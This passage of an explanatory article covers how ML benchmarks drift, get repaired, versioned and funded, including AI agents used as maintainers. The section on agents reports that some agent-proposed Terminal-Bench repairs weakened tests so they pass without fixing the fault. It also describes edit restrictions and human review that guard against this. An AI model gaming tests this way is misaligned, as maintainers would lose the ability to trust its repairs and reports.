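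The automated auditor flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers ultimately repaired, giving a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Flagging tasks at random would have given a precision of about 31%. The auditor's precision and recall are probably inflated, because the maintainers used its reports when deciding what to repair.

In a fairer test, people also checked the tasks that the auditor had passed. The test used 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 warnings but found several faults it had missed, including an incorrect reference answer. Cheaper auditing models often differed on which tasks had drifted, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solutions to find drift.

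Other groups had already repaired the same benchmark. When an instruction did not match its test, the AI company Z.ai changed the instruction to describe what the test checks, which can reveal part of the solution. Version 2.1 more often changes the test to accept any correct solution. Poolside repaired a private copy and allowed three hours for every task.

Researchers also keep using the old version of Terminal-Bench 2. *Mid-Harness* (2026) uses all 89 tasks of version 2.1, but *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), from November, uses 20 tasks from version 2.0, including four that version 2.1 had fixed. "Terminal-Bench 2" can therefore mean at least four different tests, so researchers need to report the exact version number with each score.

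### What carries over to benchmarks that train models

In a benchmark of learning methods, a baseline can serve as the reference solution. The maintainers retrain it from time to time and compare the new scores with the old ones. This check is less sensitive than rerunning a program that either passes or fails, because drift may produce a slightly worse model while the training run looks normal, as the DeepSpeed bug did.

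The formulas in the section on comparing methods give the smallest shift the check can reliably detect. With five stored runs and five new ones, the check has 80% power only for a shift of about two standard deviations. Having 100 stored runs reduces this to about 1.3 standard deviations with the same five new runs. Retraining two or three different baselines is better than retraining one, because a fault may affect only some methods.

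Training benchmarks also need a margin on resource limits, because if a baseline only just finishes in time, a slightly slower library can make it fail. Repairs take much more compute in a training benchmark than in Terminal-Bench. Correcting one Terminal-Bench task requires rerunning each agent on that task, while correcting a training set requires tuning and training every method on it again.

### Which old scores to run again

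Maintainers can work out what to rerun only if they know which version of everything produced each score. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) compares models that turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. As Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, explain, it keeps separate versions of four things:

- Tasks get a new version when the evaluation procedure changes, for example when the maintainers change how they sample examples.
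- Datasets point to one fixed revision of the source, and get a new version when someone finds duplicates or wrong labels.
- Models point to one checkpoint or one version of a commercial service.
- The benchmark's code has version numbers such as 1.12.3, in which only a change to the first number should break existing programs.

The benchmark records these versions with the results and fixes the seeds for the small classifiers and clusterings that it fits to the embeddings. The maintainers did not always follow their own rule for code, and some minor releases during a large rewrite broke users' programs. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that this caused confusion and frustration.

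With such records, the general rule is to repeat the step that changed and everything that depends on it. The table applies this rule to machine-learning benchmarks.

| Change | Scores to redo | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected metric or test labels | All methods on the affected datasets | None, if the predictions are stored and the choice of configurations stays the same |
| New test examples | All methods on that dataset | None, if the trained models are stored |
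| New training data, preprocessing or split | All methods on that dataset | Full search and training |
| Added dataset | All methods on the new dataset | Full search and training |
| Removed dataset | Averages and rankings | None |
| Bug fixed in one method | That method on every dataset | Full search and training |
| Longer time limit | Configurations that hit the old limit | Those runs only |
| New library version or hardware | A few baselines first, then all methods if the baselines shift | Everything, if the score is a training time |

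The condition in the first row matters because benchmarks often use the same metric to choose the winning configuration. If a correction changes the winner, the maintainers need the predictions from every trial, or they have to train the new winner. Elo ratings, mean ranks and performance profiles need recalculating after every change.

In the earlier example, where the full plan takes 40,000 fits, correcting the test labels of one dataset could require no training. Correcting its training labels would require 4,000 fits, a tenth of the plan, and a library update that affects every method would require all 40,000.

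### Failures without an error message

Some faults give maintainers no sign that anything needs repair. Hu and colleagues found that the fault-diagnosis method described in the section on metrics returned its suspects in input order because version 0.32 of the library scikit-network had removed a function it needed. Its code specified a minimum version of the library but no maximum.

Fifty of the benchmark's 125 input tables for one application had a repeated column name, which made another method fail in the same way. The result looked like a statistically clear reversal between two published methods, but it disappeared when Hu and colleagues removed the repeated name. For two other applications, the benchmark's code read a different table from the one described in the documentation. One method scored 0.96 with the documented table and 0.58 with the other.

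When a fault does cause an error message, different users may repair it differently. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models, 27 of which had public repositories. Only 39% of the 31 ran without changes, or about half of those with public code. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0 changed how programs call a model. Four of the 21 used the old calls without naming a version, and two others mixed old and new calls, so no version of the library could run those two.

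Two evaluators who tested the code independently ran into these failures, and both got the benchmarks to run. One rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's guide, while the other added a layer of code that translated the old calls or altered the library itself. Chu and colleagues do not report whether the scores differed, but two papers could easily use different code under the same benchmark name.

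A successor benchmark can cause similar confusion. D4RL was the most widely used collection of datasets for learning from recorded behavior, but its original code is no longer actively maintained. Its successor, Minari, recreates the datasets with the same procedure, but the results are not identical. Omi and colleagues warn that some scores may differ from published ones. They also note that papers have copied scores between different versions of the same simulated environment.

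The scale of the scores can change too. D4RL supplies a fixed expert score for each environment, but Minari has them only for datasets taken from D4RL. Omi and colleagues therefore used the average return of each dataset's recordings as the expert score. Suppose a random policy gets 0 points, an expert gets 1,000, and the recordings in one dataset average 500. A policy that earns 450 points then has a normalised score of 0.45 with the fixed expert score and 0.90 with the dataset average. Anyone who switches from D4RL to Minari should retrain the baselines instead of copying their scores.

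### Who does the work and who pays

Someone has to rerun baselines, check submissions, host the data and pay for the computing. MTEB divides this work among many people. More than 170 contributors have helped develop it, and model developers often run the evaluations themselves and submit the results for public review. Hugging Face hosts most of the datasets.

Checking submissions can take considerable effort. MTEB's leaderboard used to copy the scores that developers reported, and when the maintainers switched to verified results, they found some of the reported scores hard to reproduce. Some models need a word such as "query" in front of each text, and others need a different prompt for each kind of task. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until MTEB's code could add such prefixes.

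The maintainers also have to settle disputes about the rules. At one point, the leaderboard hid models known to have trained on any of the benchmark's datasets but showed models whose training data were unknown. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest about what they had trained on, so the maintainers replaced the filter with a more gradual one.

Money limits what maintainers can check. The Terminal-Bench audit had support from American research agencies, companies and Stanford's computing cluster, but Buchanan and colleagues tested longer time limits on only some of their agents because of the cost. AlgoPerf's organisers paid for scoring, while MLPerf leaves that cost to entrants.

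Researchers have little professional reason to maintain a benchmark. Chu and colleagues found that papers with runnable code had more citations than papers without accessible code, but found no significant link between citations and the quality or upkeep of the code. They argue that academic careers reward creating a new benchmark more than maintaining an existing one, and that short grants make continuous work hard to sustain.

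Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues tracked 28 tools for testing how well models cope with altered or hostile inputs (*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, 2026). In January 2026, five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main code, and the owner of one had made it read-only. The estimated median time until a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. An inactive tool may still work, but its users can't count on anyone to fix it if a library update breaks it.

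### When the maintainers leave

Papers with Code was a website that linked papers to their code and collected their benchmark scores. It had about 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) says that users had no warning and that the address now leads to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face. Codesota wants to replace the site, so it is not a neutral source, but Coursera also reports the closure and says the data are still public. The scores therefore survived, but nobody was updating or correcting them on the site any more.

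A Hugging Face employee, Niels, has since been rebuilding the service. AI agents read the papers and create the leaderboards, and he checks the results. This is faster than collecting scores by hand, but the new service again depends on one person.

Results can also become hard to find while they are still online. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* keeps the results from the leaderboard's first version. In the discussion *Archive of the last leaderboard*, a user who relied on those results for work complained that they had disappeared. A maintainer replied that users could find their location in the blog and the documentation. A link on the leaderboard's own page would have avoided the problem.

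A benchmark's maintainers can prepare for its end by storing its data, code, predictions and version records somewhere that doesn't depend on them. This is much easier while they are still around to explain the files.

### AI agents as maintainers

AI agents can already do some benchmark maintenance. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine programs that run language models on Apple computers. These programs change often, and the maintainers aim to publish new results every two weeks. An AI agent, Claude Code, installs the updates, runs the benchmark and proposes repairs. It may edit only the settings for each model and the code that connects each program to the benchmark. People control the test questions and scoring, and review the agent's changes before producing official results.

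In April 2026, an update to MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, broke three of the programs. The agent returned one to the older version of the library and installed available fixes for the other two. Two worked again in the same round, but the third stayed broken. The agent also found that one program produced unreadable answers to about 92% of the questions in a classification test because the program's copy of the model lacked the markers that separate the parts of a conversation.

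These incidents come from five runs within two weeks, so they don't show that an agent can maintain a benchmark for years. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their older files lack a complete record of program versions and do not identify the exact model behind the agent. They also have no formal estimate of the variation between runs. In a few accidental repeats, most speeds changed by less than 6%, but one changed by 20%. Without a good estimate of this variation, neither an agent nor a person can tell whether a small change came from an update or from chance.

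The restriction on what the agent may edit matters because the easiest way to make a failing test pass is often to weaken the test. Buchanan and colleagues saw this among proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench, some of which loosened the test without fixing the underlying fault. Their agents can therefore only propose changes, with at most five repair attempts per run. Agents also don't reduce the computing time that retraining takes. SiliconBench allows each program an hour for its speed tests, far less than one AlgoPerf submission needs.

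### Frozen, numbered or continuously updated

A frozen benchmark never changes after release. This policy suits a single competition, or a study that others should be able to repeat exactly. It is also the only policy that needs almost no staff, provided the benchmark uses no outside services and someone has saved copies of everything it depends on. It has the same drawbacks as a frozen environment, and the benchmark will eventually become too easy.

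Continuous updates suit benchmarks like SiliconBench, where scoring takes little compute and the thing being tested changes quickly. Some tests of language models, such as LiveCodeBench, also keep adding new questions so that models can't have seen them in training. For most benchmarks of learning methods, continuous updates are impractical. In the compute example, one full rerun would take 32 GPUs about 52 days, too long for updates every two weeks. Leaving old methods with scores from older versions instead would make the leaderboard unfair.

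Numbered releases are the best choice for most benchmarks that involve training models. The maintainers collect repairs and publish them together with a list of changes and the rerun scores. This extends the earlier advice on upgrading the environment between rounds to the whole benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases for agent benchmarks too, with a fingerprint of every task in each release. Between releases, the maintainers can retrain a few baselines regularly to check for drift and announce a serious error at once without changing the official scores.

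When a benchmark is updated, it helps to run several methods on both versions, as Buchanan and colleagues did with their 19 agents. If all the scores shift by about the same amount, older results are still a rough guide to the ranking. If the order changes, comparing results across versions is unreliable. The methods should differ in design and include some with similar scores, because a few very strong and very weak ones would keep their order after almost any fix.
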